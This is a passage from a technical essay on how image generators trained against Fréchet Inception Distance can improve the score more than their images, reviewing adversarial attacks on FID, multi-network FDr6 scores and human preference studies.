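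Their objective never mentions a mean or a covariance, yet it matches both. If every noise image had exactly the features of its photograph, the two sets of features would be identical and so would all their statistics. When the match is only approximate, the errors limit the score:

$$\mathrm{FD} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|\phi(x_i) - \phi(r_i)\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a noise image and $r_i$ is the photograph it imitates. This again holds because FD is the smallest mean squared distance needed to move one cloud onto the other, and moving each noise image to its own photograph is one way to do this. A root-mean-square error of about 0.023 across the 2048 features would be enough to guarantee an FID of at most 1.05.

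This also means the attack works at any scale. An attacker can process the images one at a time and still match the statistics of a full dataset, whereas an attack on the batch FID needs the whole batch in memory. The one-at-a-time attack is also harder than necessary, because FID only requires the statistics of the set to match. An attacker would have many more solutions if the images only had to match those statistics together, even if no single image had features like those of a real photograph.

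The ImageNet score of 1.05 cannot be compared with the 1.68 of real validation photographs, because the noise images copy the features of the photographs used to score them.

Alfarra and colleagues attacked the Inception Score in the same way. They assigned each noise image a random class and adjusted the image until the classifier predicted that class with high confidence, so the predictions were confident for each image and varied across the set. The CIFAR-10-sized noise images scored 94.87, about eight times the 11.54 of the real photographs. With FID, noise can at least do no better than tie with real photographs, because a set of photographs compared with itself already scores the minimum of zero.

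### Changing the generator's input instead

In a second group of experiments, Alfarra and colleagues altered the random vectors that go into a generator instead of altering pixels directly. This attack is weaker because it is limited to images the generator can produce. They used StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and computed each score from 70,000 images.

StyleGAN2 converts its random input $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$. Users can apply truncation, which replaces $w$ with $\alpha w + (1-\alpha)\bar w$, where $\bar w$ is the average of $w$ over many inputs. Setting $\alpha = 0.7$ pulls every face towards the average one, which makes the faces cleaner but more alike, and $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing. The faces at $\alpha = 0.7$ looked best and had the fewest artifacts, but their FID was 21.81, compared with 2.65 at $\alpha = 1$ and 9.31 at $\alpha = 1.3$.

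Alfarra and colleagues regard this as a failure of FID, but it is only partly one, because FID also measures variety and the truncated faces are less varied than the photographs. The comparison does show that FID can't be used to judge how good individual images look.

They then searched for a change to each $z$ that moved the features of the resulting face away from those of a real face. They set no limit on this change, but it was small on average. At $\alpha = 1$, the FID rose from 2.65 to 31.68, and the faces acquired obvious artifacts. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the faces still looked remarkably good, but the FID rose to 34.10, slightly worse than the score of the faces with obvious artifacts.

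Changing $w$ directly gave a starker example. Only 20 steps at $\alpha = 1$ raised the FID from 2.65 to 6.42 and left visible flaws in the faces. That score is still far better than the 21.81 of the unattacked truncated faces, which look cleaner.

### Lowering a generator's score

None of these attacks would help a developer cheat. The photographs got worse scores, the noise would be obvious at a glance, and the changes to StyleGAN2's input raised its FID. Gao and colleagues came closest to a useful attack when they froze pMF-B, the smallest of the pixel MeanFlow generators, and learned one pattern of pixel changes to add to every image it produced. They optimized the pattern only to minimize FID and report no limit on its size. FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56, but the pattern covered the images in clearly visible high-frequency noise, a fine texture that changes from pixel to pixel.

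The pattern lowered FID by 23% even though it made every image worse. The generator did not change, so none of the improvement can come from better image generation. Post-training the same generator on Inception features lowered its FID to 0.77, a drop more than three times as large. The pattern and the post-training could lower FID in different ways, so comparing the two drops does not show how much of the gain from post-training comes from such patterns.

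A single pattern also can't correct each image separately. For 256 by 256 images, the same 196,608 numbers are added to all 50,000 images. If Inception's features depended linearly on the pixels, the pattern would shift every image's features by the same amount, and only the mean term of FID could change. Inception is not linear, so a shared pattern can change the covariance too.

Ordinary image compression has also lowered a generator's FID, with much less visible damage. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that had been stored as JPEGs at quality 75. The generator's images had an FID of 4.00 when saved losslessly and 3.48 when the same images were saved as JPEGs at quality 87. The training photographs contained slight compression artifacts that the generator had only partly reproduced, and compressing its images added some of the missing ones. On FFHQ, whose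 photographs were collected without such compression, compressing the generated images only made the FID worse.

Compressing the generated images is an easy way to improve FID by half a point. It is not an adversarial attack, because it uses no gradient and makes the images more similar to the training files, though in a respect that few people care about. It works only if the training images contain compression traces that the generator fails to reproduce.

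Alfarra and colleagues suggest that developers could improve their scores by adding imperceptible perturbations to their generators' images, but they did not test this. A brief search of the preprint literature found no experiment that uses gradients to lower a generator's FID with changes that people cannot see. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the claim is an extrapolation from attacks with other goals.

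This extrapolation is fairly well supported. pMF-B has an FID of 3.31, so the root-mean-square distance from its images' features to their targets under the map $T$ is $\sqrt{3.31} \approx 1.8$. When Alfarra and colleagues changed ImageNet photographs by at most 0.01 per pixel, FID rose to 7,929. By the inequality above, the features must have moved a root-mean-square distance of at least $\sqrt{7929} \approx 89$, about 49 times as far as pMF-B's features would need to move.

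An attacker could lower FD by moving features only part of the way to their targets. If every image's features moved a fraction $s$ of the way to $T(x)$, FD would fall to $(1-s)^2$ of its original value. Moving them halfway would cut pMF-B's FID from 3.31 to 0.83, about what 50 epochs of post-training achieved.

The weak point in this argument is that lowering FID requires moving each image's features in a particular way, and some of those movements may be hard to produce with tiny pixel changes. An attack that only has to push features away can use whichever direction Inception amplifies most. The noise experiment shows that gradient descent can bring features close to prescribed targets, but it let the pixels change freely. Neither experiment combined a prescribed target with a tight limit on the pixels.

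Combining them would be straightforward. Researchers could generate 50,000 images with a frozen generator, compute $T$ once, and search for a change of at most 0.01 per pixel that moves each image's features towards its target. At 100 steps per image, this takes 5 million forward and backward passes through Inception, about 4% as many as a full 100-epoch FD-loss run. They would then round the images to ordinary 8-bit files before scoring them, because rounding might erase changes this small. Raters should see no difference between the original and altered images, and scoring both sets with a held-out feature network would show whether the gain was confined to Inception.

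Even a successful attack of this kind would be hard to hide in a published generator. A developer could build a single fixed pattern into the last layer, but changing each image differently would require an extra network to compute the changes or a new search for every image. Training on FID removes this obstacle because the generator can learn to add whatever lowers the loss. Testing whether this happens in practice requires studying generators trained on FID, since editing the output pixels of a frozen generator cannot show what training would teach it.

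## Do images look better when training lowers FID?

The best generators that Yang and colleagues post-trained on Inception features alone have an FID of 0.72, well below the 1.68 of real validation photographs. The generated images plainly don't look more real than photographs, so some of the fall in FID must come from changes that people don't notice or don't care about. Estimating how much requires computing distances for the same images with other feature networks and having people judge them.

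### How a generator can beat real photographs

FD-loss trains a generator to match the feature statistics of the training photographs, and FID then scores the generator against those same statistics. The validation photographs were not optimized to match them.

Any sample of 50,000 images also has some excess FID because it is finite, but this probably explains less than half of the 1.68. The generator's score comes from 50,000 images too, so its excess can't be larger than its whole score of 0.72. If the photographs have about the same excess, at least 0.96 of their score is a genuine difference between the two collections. (The excess depends on how the features are spread, so this assumes a similar spread in generated and real features.)

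A low score against the training set also doesn't establish how close the generator is to new photographs. The square root of FD obeys the triangle inequality. By this measure, the generator is $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$ from the training statistics, and the validation photographs are $\sqrt{1.68} \approx 1.30$ from them. The distance between the generator and the validation photographs can therefore be anything from 0.45 to 2.15, or an FID between 0.2 and 4.6. Yang and colleagues compute all their scores against the training set, so their results don't narrow this range.

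### A ratio for each feature network

A score against new photographs would still depend on Inception. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the Fréchet distance with five more feature networks. To put the six distances on a common scale, they divided each one by the distance that real validation photographs get on the same network. They call the result FDr:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

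Here $\phi$ is the feature network. FDr6 is the plain average of the six ratios, and real validation photographs score exactly 1 on it.

| Feature network | What it learned to do | Features per image | FD of validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Sort images into ImageNet classes | 2048 | 1.68 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | Fill in hidden parts of images, then sort images into classes | 1024 | 56.87 |
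| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for different views of one image, without labels | 1024 | 14.19 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of images | 1024 | 0.04 |
| SigLIP2 | Match images with text | 1152 | 0.60 |
| CLIP | Match images with text | 1024 | 5.60 |

Inception and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The other four are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate every patch to every other.

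FDr6 can separate generators with nearly equal FIDs. LightningDiT and the pixel version of Drift-L, two recent ImageNet generators, have FIDs of 1.42 and 1.43, but their FDr6 scores are 4.57 and 10.51. No generator that Yang and colleagues tested scored close to 1, and the best score among earlier generators was 3.04.

FD is a squared distance, so an FDr of 2 means that generated images are about 1.4 times as far from the training set as validation images are, not "perceptually twice as far," as Yang and colleagues interpret it. For example, suppose a generator's feature covariance is correct and only its mean is off. If the validation mean lies 1 unit from the training mean and the generated mean lies 2 units away, the two FDs are 1 and 4, so the FDr is 4. The FDr of 31 that pMF-B gets on SigLIP2 features means about 5.6 times as far.

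The word "perceptually" is also unsupported, because the calculation uses no human judgements. After post-training on Inception features, pMF-B has an FDr of 0.48 on Inception and 26.02 on SigLIP2. These can't both be perceptual distances, because the same images would then look closer to the training photographs than real photographs do, and also many times further away.

The averaging also affects what FDr6 measures. SigLIP2 and CLIP together contribute 66% of the sum behind pMF-B's FDr6, while Inception contributes 2%, so for this generator at least, FDr6 mostly measures distance in features learned from text and images together. Yang and colleagues say that FDr6 should not replace human evaluation and that its value depends on which networks go into it. For example, the 2026 paper *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* reports FDr6 for its FD-loss runs but a five-network version,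 FDr5, for its main experiments, so the two sets of scores can't be compared.

### Training on one network at a time

If FID measured image quality well, training on Inception features should also reduce the distances on the other networks by about as much as any other choice would. Yang and colleagues tested this by post-training copies of pMF-B for 50 epochs, each on a different feature network, with everything else the same:

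| Trained on | FID | FDr6 | FDr on CLIP | Fall in average FDr on the five other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base generator) | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 | |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 | 20% |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 8.46 | 19.66 | 37% |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 | 32% |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 | 43% |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 | 38% |

The last column is arithmetic from the published ratios and leaves out the network that the generator trained on.

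FID and FDr6 rank the five trained generators in almost exactly opposite orders. Training on SigLIP2 more than doubled the base generator's FID but gave the best FDr6. The trained generator with the best FID had the worst FDr6.

Training on Inception still lowered the ratios on all five other networks, so the generator did not lower its FID purely by exploiting Inception. But these improvements were small compared with the improvement in FID. FID fell by 76%, while the ratio on CLIP, a network that none of these generators trained on, fell by 10%.

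The comparison partly favours SigLIP2. Its own ratio fell from 31.03 to 3.61, which accounts for more than half of the improvement in FDr6. The table's last column leaves out the network each run was trained on, and there MAE gives the largest fall and SigLIP2 is about level with ConvNeXt. All five runs are also checked with CLIP, but CLIP learned from images and text, as SigLIP2 did, so it may favour the SigLIP2 run.

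The plain average also gives most of the weight to the networks with the largest ratios. A geometric mean, in which halving any ratio counts the same, would put ConvNeXt first with a fall of 53%, with SigLIP2 and Inception nearly tied at 40% and 38%. FDr6 is therefore good evidence that FID misses something, but much weaker evidence about which network is best to train on.

Yang and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks tend to improve FID, while transformers improve FDr6 more. This is partly because FID itself uses a convolutional network, while four of the six networks in FDr6 are transformers. They also looked at the images and judged that the generator with an FID of 0.81 did not make the best samples, and that generators trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure. They did not ask raters to compare these particular generators.

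### Where the two scores part

The longer runs of 100 epochs on nine generators show how far Inception-only training carries over to other networks. FID fell below 0.8 for all nine, but FDr6 did not always follow:

| Generator | FDr6 before | FDr6 after training on Inception | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| pMF-B | 13.70 | 10.66 | −22% |
| pMF-L | 9.09 | 6.19 | −32% |
| pMF-H | 6.87 | 4.86 | −29% |
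| iMF-B | 15.29 | 11.34 | −26% |
| iMF-L | 9.06 | 6.63 | −27% |
| iMF-XL | 8.39 | 6.01 | −28% |
| JiT-B | 15.65 | 22.48 | +44% |
| JiT-L | 10.73 | 12.75 | +19% |
| JiT-H | 7.66 | 10.18 | +33% |

The six generators that already worked in one step improved by about a quarter on FDr6. The best of them, pMF-H, has a record FID of 0.72, but its FDr6 of 4.86 is worse than the 3.57 of BAR-L, an earlier generator with an FID of 1.01.

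All three JiT generators got worse on FDr6, which averages over six networks, even though their FID improved greatly. JiT-B's FID fell from 3.71 to 0.76 while its FDr6 rose from 15.65 to 22.48. However, the "before" scores come from 50 steps of generation and the "after" scores from a single pass. Without post-training, JiT-L's FDr6 with a single pass was 214.75. Training on Inception features therefore greatly improved one-step generation, but the images were still further from real photographs, as measured by FDr6, than those from the original 50-step generators.

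For JiT-H, almost all of the damage appears in the ratios on MAE and SigLIP2, which rose from 5.65 to 13.21 and from 11.91 to 20.70. The ratio on DINOv2 rose slightly, and those on ConvNeXt and CLIP fell slightly. FDr6 would have shown no harm from the JiT-H conversion if it had included only the other four networks.

The clearest disagreement between FID and FDr6, which averages over six networks, comes from pMF-B, a generator that used one step throughout. With the overlong queue of 500,000 images, its FID still fell from 3.31 to 1.22, a score that few published generators beat, but its FDr6 rose from 13.70 to 17.67. The ratio on CLIP alone rose from 23.30 to 33.92. The failed run that used only the current batch had almost the same FDr6, 17.06, but its FID was 3.84. Judged by FDr6, both runs damaged the generator, although the first was a great success judged by FID.

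### What people thought of FID's rankings

More agreement among feature networks does not guarantee better-looking images, since the networks could share a fault, so people have to look at the images. The largest study of human judgments predates FD-loss. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 responses from more than 1,000 paid participants on images from 41 generators across four datasets (CIFAR-10, ImageNet, faces and bedrooms).

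In each trial, a participant saw one image, either from a generator or from its training set, and judged whether it was real or fake. A generator's score is the human error rate, the share of images that people misjudged. A higher error rate means more convincing images, and guessing would give 50%.

The error rate did not rise steadily as FID fell, so FID did not reliably track realism. Outside CIFAR-10, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the error rate and any common score computed on Inception features. The clearest pattern was a difference between types of generator. People found diffusion models' images the most realistic on three of the four datasets and about as realistic as GANs' images on faces, but GANs often had the better FID.

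The correlations alone are limited evidence because each dataset had only 8 to 13 generators. With 8, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the test could easily miss a moderate relationship. The repeated advantage of diffusion models in people's judgements is stronger evidence.

FID also rewards variety, which the participants did not judge, so Stein and colleagues measured how varied the images were within each ImageNet class. GigaGAN, a large GAN, had a better FID than most diffusion models, but it matched the variety of the training photographs less closely. People also did not mistake unusual photographs for fakes, a mistake that would have penalized varied generators.

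When Stein and colleagues kept the Fréchet formula but replaced Inception with DINOv2, the scores agreed much better with the human error rate. They recommended dropping Inception from all such evaluations. Two years earlier, in *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Jung and Keuper (2021) had also found that FID did not match human perception, but replacing Inception with other image classifiers only shifted the rankings towards different biases. The two results are compatible, since DINOv2 learned without labels and is not a classifier.

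Later work extended the criticism beyond ImageNet-style generators. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) report that FID contradicts human raters and that Inception poorly represents the varied images of text-to-image models. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* reports that, across six datasets, FID tended to improve with sample quality when the reference images were tightly concentrated, but could get worse as samples got better when the reference images were widely dispersed.

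All of this evidence comes from generators trained with ordinary losses, so it can't show how people would rate a generator after training on FID. By Goodhart's law, even a feature network that ranks ordinary generators well may rank generators poorly once they are trained against it.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, tested this with DINOv2, the network that Stein and colleagues had recommended. They trained a copy of pMF-H for 1,000 steps to match real photographs in DINOv2 features only. They scored it with a sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two clouds of points along many random directions, and scaled the score so that real validation photographs get 1. The score fell from 1.81 to 1.01, so on DINOv2 features the generated images were about as close to the training set as real photographs were. Images in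 some classes did become realistic, including a lizard that was hard to tell from a photograph, but a generated typewriter still had an implausible arrangement of keys. These two examples were hand-picked, but the typewriter is enough to show that matching the score of real photographs on one good network does not make every image realistic.

### The votes on post-trained generators

Yang and colleagues asked 17 people to compare images from the team's generators. Each trial showed two 3 × 3 grids of images from the same ImageNet class, and the voter picked the grid with higher visual fidelity or called a tie. The voting page hid the generators' names and shuffled left and right. Yang and colleagues removed incomplete or invalid responses, which left 2,929 votes. They split each tie evenly between the two sides, so a generator that won 50% of its trials, tied 20% and lost 30% would have a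 preference score of 60%.

One group of trials compared a post-trained generator from each of three families with its base generator, starting both from the same random noise. Voters preferred the post-trained version in all three families. For JiT, they preferred images made in one pass to images from the slow multi-step original.

The other trials compared three generators with real validation photographs. The post-trained pMF-H did best of the three, but voters still preferred the photographs, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs. The paper's text gives only these orderings, and the preference percentages are in a chart.

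If the votes were spread evenly over the six pairings, each pairing got about 490, which would give a standard error of roughly two percentage points if every vote were independent. The votes were not fully independent, because each of the 17 voters cast about 170 on average, and such a small group can share habits. Large preferences would still be meaningful, but a score of 53% or 54% would mean little. The voters also judged only fidelity. Nine images give a hint of variety, but a generator that made nine excellent, nearly identical goldfish could have won its trial.

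Every post-trained generator in the study was an FD-SIM generator, which Yang and colleagues trained on SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features together. The study included no FD-Inception generators, which are trained on Inception features alone, so the votes don't measure the effect of training on FID by itself.

FID can't fill this gap because it hardly distinguishes the two kinds of generator. The FD-SIM version of pMF-H has an FID of 0.77 and the FD-Inception version 0.72, but their FDr6 scores are 1.89 and 4.86. A difference of 0.05 in FID might disappear if the models were retrained. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) point out that most papers report one score from one trained model with one sampling seed, and they measured how much FID varies with the seeds across several hundred networks.

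The evidence that training on FID alone improves images is weaker. Distances on held-out feature networks fell for the pMF and iMF generators. Yang and colleagues also write that pMF-B looked better after Inception training lowered its FID to 0.81, though not necessarily better than other generators with FIDs between 1.0 and 1.5. The study could have tested this directly, with about a thousand more votes, by comparing the FD-Inception version of pMF-H with its base generator and with the FD-SIM version.

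Feng and colleagues used PickScore, a model trained on people's choices to predict which image they would prefer for a given text, in place of human voters. They trained the FD-SIM version of pMF-H further with a different distance on ten feature networks, then generated 4,000 pairs of images from the old and new versions, using matched noise. PickScore favoured the new version in 71.2% of the pairs.

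PickScore also rated the new generator's images above real photographs in 63.6% of classes. But it rates how well an image suits the name of its class, so a clean, typical picture of a typewriter could beat a cluttered photograph of one without looking more real. Yang and colleagues' voters had preferred photographs to the images from every generator they saw. The newer generator may be better than any of those, but its images are still further from the training set than real photographs are, at 1.30 against 1 on Feng and colleagues' own sliced Wasserstein score, averaged over 14 feature networks.

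## What does FID overlook that a generator can exploit?

Post-training on Inception features improved FID far more than distances computed with other feature networks, so some of the resulting changes must affect FID strongly and the other distances only slightly.

A generator can exploit three properties of FID. FID compares sets of images using only the mean and covariance of their Inception features. The Inception network is far more sensitive than people are to some pixel changes and barely responds to others. Its features mostly reflect which ImageNet classes an image resembles.

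### Sets that share a mean and a covariance

Suppose that Inception had only one feature, and that its values for real photographs followed a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now take a generator whose images all have a value of either +1 or −1, with equal odds. Its mean is 0, and its standard deviation is 1 because every value lies exactly 1 away from the mean. Therefore

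$$\mathrm{FD} = (0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$$

The two sets are nevertheless very different. About 38% of the real photographs have values between −0.5 and 0.5, and about 32% lie beyond ±1, but the generator makes no images in either range. If the feature measured how much of the frame a dog fills, real photographs would show dogs of many sizes, while the generator would draw only two. Training on FD would not fix this, because the gradient is zero once the mean and standard deviation match.

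The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), proposed by Bińkowski and colleagues, also misses the difference in this example, even though it compares one more statistic. It compares the first three moments of the features: their averages, the averages of their squares and pairwise products, and the averages of their cubes and three-way products. Both distributions are symmetric around zero, so their average cubes are both zero, and so is KID. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 3 for the real photographs and 1 for the generator.

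The example extends to 2,048 features. For any mean and covariance in 2,048 dimensions, there are 2,049 points with exactly those statistics. They are the corners of a stretched simplex, the many-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. With one feature, the corners are the pair ±1. If a generator could make 2,049 images with those features, about two per ImageNet class, and repeated each one about 24 times, its FID over 50,000 images would be almost zero.

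Such images may not exist, since Inception's features can't be negative and some of the corners probably have negative coordinates. There is also evidence that post-trained generators don't repeat images this much. After training on Inception features, Yang and colleagues' nine generators had recall as high as that of real validation photographs. A generator with only a few thousand different images would cover far fewer of the real photographs.

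A milder version, such as a generator that makes too few in-between cases, would be harder to notice. FDr6 could also miss this because it averages six Fréchet distances, each using only a mean and a covariance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that limitation.

### Pixel changes that Inception misses or exaggerates

A small change $\delta$ to the 196,608 pixel values of a 256 by 256 image changes Inception's features by approximately $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each feature changes with each pixel value. Because $J$ has only 2048 rows, at least 194,560 independent directions of pixel change at any given image, about 99% of the total, leave every feature unchanged to first order.

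The gradient that reaches the pixels is $J^\top g$, where $g$ is the gradient of FD with respect to the image's features. For a change in one of these directions,

$$\delta^\top (J^\top g) = (J\delta)^\top g = 0$$

so the loss neither rewards nor penalizes it. If an update to the generator's weights introduces a flaw of this kind as a side effect, the FID loss gives no push to remove it.

Counting directions does not show how many of them matter to people, because many are pixel patterns that nobody would notice. But Inception's design suggests that at least one kind of visible flaw raises FID only a little. Its last pooling layer averages each feature map over an 8 by 8 grid of positions, and the average is the same wherever on the grid the activity occurs, so the features record what is in a picture much better than where it is.

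Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that the feature spaces known to agree with human perception have about 6 million dimensions, partly because they encode position. Nobody could reliably estimate distribution statistics in a space that large from a finite number of images, so features that match human perception may be poorly suited to comparing whole sets of images. They also note that ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture rather than shape. A dog with convincing fur and a misplaced leg may therefore raise a generator's FID very little. The two-headed dogs from the BigGAN experiment are consistent with this explanation, but also with the one based on counting features.

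The pixel attacks relied on the opposite kind of change, which people can hardly see but which moves the features a long way. Suppose a feature rises or falls by 0.01 for each unit of change in a pixel value, depending on the pixel, and each of the image's 196,608 pixel values can change by at most 0.01. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the feature typically moves by $0.01 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{196{,}608} \approx 0.04$. If every sign agrees with the gradient, the contributions add up to $0.01 \times 0.01 \times 196{,}608 \approx 20$. The second pattern is no more visible than the first but moves the feature about 440 times as far.

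A network's features can change little under random noise but a lot under a pattern chosen to move them. Ordinary classifier training does little to prevent this because its images don't contain such patterns. Adversarial training adds them by searching at each step for the small change to an image that most harms the prediction, then training the network to give the correct label anyway. The standard Inception weights come from ordinary training, which is why pixel attacks on FID succeed easily.

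A generator trained on FID receives the gradient $J^\top g$ at every step, and the signs in that gradient are the ones an attacker would choose. The generator has less freedom than an attacker because one set of weights produces all its images, but those weights can easily produce a fine repeated texture, like the pattern that Gao and colleagues added to pMF-B's images.

Changes that FID exaggerates give the generator a reason to add something to its images, while changes it misses only leave existing flaws uncorrected. According to Gao and colleagues, the underlying problem is that the feature network never changes, so the same weaknesses remain throughout training and the generator becomes increasingly specialized to them.

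FID depends partly on which copy of Inception computes it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues scored the same StyleGAN2 faces with the Inception-v3 networks supplied with TensorFlow and PyTorch, which have the same architecture but different weights. The faces scored 5.30 with the TensorFlow network and 3.69 with the PyTorch one, while repeated evaluations varied by only about 0.05. Cat pictures scored 8.25 and 6.64. A generator that lowers FID by less than this gap of about 1.6 may have adapted to one set of weights rather than learned to make images more like photographs.

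### Images with the right ImageNet classes

A single linear layer turns Inception's features into a score for each class. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore argue that the features correspond almost directly to ImageNet classes. Across training snapshots of StyleGAN2, FID computed from the class scores correlated almost perfectly with the usual FID.

They then adapted Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the regions of an image that drive a classifier's decision, to find which parts of an image affect FID most. Since FID needs a whole set of images, they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images and added the image of interest. They took the gradient of FID with respect to that image's activations just before the final averaging step, where each of the 2048 feature maps is still an 8 by 8 grid. They weighted each map by its mean squared gradient and summed the weighted maps to get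 a heatmap.

For faces that StyleGAN2 generated after training on FFHQ, FID was most sensitive to regions that were mostly outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception classified the pictures as "seat belt", "bow tie", "mortarboard" and the like, and the heatmaps were brightest where those objects would be. For cats, the bright regions fell mostly on the animal, because ImageNet has several cat classes, but background objects such as washbasins still mattered. As a check, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues added noise separately to the more important and less important halves of the pixels, and noise in the more important half raised FID more.

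If FID depends so heavily on classes, choosing images that fall into the right ones should alone lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each class. They then generated images and discarded any whose class already had enough, until the counts matched. This lowered FID by about 10% on each of five datasets.

Their stronger experiment used a pool of 250,000 generated images. They gave each image a weight and adjusted the weights by gradient descent to minimize the FID of the weighted set, which took around 100,000 iterations and 48 hours. Finally, they drew 50,000 images from the pool with probabilities set by the weights. The generator and the pixels stayed the same throughout, so only the selection of images changed. These are the results on FFHQ, including Fréchet distances computed with three other networks:

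| Feature network | Random images | Classes matched | Weights optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (FID) | 5.30 | 4.70 (−11.3%) | 1.78 (−66.4%) |
| ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 5.59 (−8.5%) | 3.85 (−37.0%) |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | 1.42 | 1.41 (−0.7%) | 1.24 (−12.7%) |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 2.76 | 2.74 (−0.7%) | 2.64 (−4.3%) |

Across the five datasets, optimizing the weights lowered FID by 42% to 72% and the CLIP distance by 4% to 11%. The improvement is smaller when the feature network's training was less like ImageNet classification. Much of it remains when the distance is measured with ResNet-50, a different network, because ResNet-50 learned the same classes.

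A 60% improvement in FID should be obvious in the images, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in unselected samples. The optimization hadn't simply removed the bad images either, since visible flaws were roughly as common in the 10% of images with the largest weights as in the 10% with the smallest. The researchers inspected the images themselves rather than using raters, so a small improvement remains possible. The CLIP distance might also be less sensitive than FID, but they respond that it fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images visibly improved.

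To test how much of the gain came from classes, they repeated the optimization with each image's features replaced by a list of zeros and ones marking its $N$ most probable ImageNet classes. They chose weights to match the statistics of these lists, including which classes tend to occur together. FID fell sharply even for small $N$ and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 that the full features gave. Matching classes from the middle of each image's ranking had a much weaker effect. The CLIP distance stayed almost constant throughout.

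The resampled sets also scored better on measures that use more than the mean and covariance. On FFHQ, KID fell by 87.5%. The RBF-KID variant, which in principle compares all the moments and would detect the ±1 example, fell by 88.1%. The main weakness in this experiment was therefore in Inception's features rather than in the Fréchet formula. But resampling can only reuse images the generator already makes, so a generator trained on FID might still exploit the formula as well.

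Class content can also lower FID by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN whose discriminator uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces, choosing versions with similar FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces had many more distortions, and its CLIP distance was significantly worse. They attribute this to the pretrained discriminator, which they say led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet-like aspects of the training photographs, although the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

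Generators that already produce ImageNet images of a requested class probably have less to gain from matching the main class. Yang and colleagues generated exactly 50 images for each class, so the counts were roughly right from the start. A generator could still match secondary classes, such as background objects, more closely without improving the main subject.

Replacing Inception with another network still leaves FID with weaknesses, though different ones, as Jung and Keuper found when they ranked GANs with other classifiers. The ResNet-50 row above shows that the new network can also share a weakness with Inception. Similarly, when Yang and colleagues converted JiT-L into a one-step generator by training on SigLIP2 features alone, its FDr on MAE features rose to 27.68, from 8.07 for the original 50-step generator. Training on Inception features alone gave 15.28, so the newer network did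 worse by this measure.

### What happened during training

Gao and colleagues' JiT-B run is the clearest record of a generator improving its score and nothing else. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, FDr fell by 29.4% on Inception features and rose by 8.5% on CLIP features. Since these are squared distances, the generated images moved about 16% closer to the training set on Inception features and about 4% further away on CLIP features.

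One explanation consistent with this is that JiT-B's one-step images are useless at first, so almost any change that lowers FID also improves them. Later, when most of the flaws that Inception is strongly sensitive to are gone, further reductions in FID would come increasingly from changes that only Inception is sensitive to. In this comparison, Gao and colleagues' curves cover one run and one held-out network, so they can't show when that shift usually happens.

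Longer training isn't always harmful. Yang and colleagues' 100-epoch runs on Inception features ended with a slightly better FDr6 than their separate 50-epoch runs for both pMF-B and JiT-L.

Yang and colleagues also pushed a generator to an extreme on purpose. They had found that the Inception Score (IS) can be used as a loss too, with a queue of past images like the one for FID. In a stress test, they optimized pMF-B for Inception-based scores with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, 100 times their usual setting:

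| | IS | FID | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 232.2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B before post-training | 254.6 | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| pMF-B after the stress test | 660 | 2.09 | 50.66 |

The images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, yet the generator's FID had improved by more than a third and was level with that of SiT-XL/2, a much larger generator that takes 250 steps and has an FID of 2.12. In their early experiments, Yang and colleagues repeatedly got poor-looking images with an FID between 0.9 and 2.1 and an IS between 500 and 900, which led them to look for a broader metric.

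An IS of 660 means that the classifier was highly confident in its predictions. If the images cover all 1,000 classes evenly, dividing 1,000 by the score gives roughly the number of classes over which the classifier spreads its prediction for a typical image. This number is about 1.5 for the stress-test images and 4.3 for real photographs. The stress test shows that Inception-based scores can diverge from image quality. Because it both changed the learning rate and aimed for an extreme IS, it doesn't show that ordinary training on FID would cause the same damage.

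Training on FID alone also makes Inception more confident, though far less so. The nine generators that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception features had IS values from 254.2 to 296.0 beforehand and from 293.8 to 298.8 afterwards. The final values were almost equal and well above the 232.2 of real validation photographs.

One possible reason is that the target statistics come from ImageNet's training photographs, which Inception was also trained on. Classifiers are usually more confident about images they were trained on, so a generator that matches these statistics may be reproducing extra confidence that comes from Inception's training and not from how real photographs look. This extra confidence could also account for part of the validation photographs' FID of 1.68. Computing the IS of 50,000 training photographs would test this explanation, and a result near 295 would support it.

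### Which weakness did a given run use?

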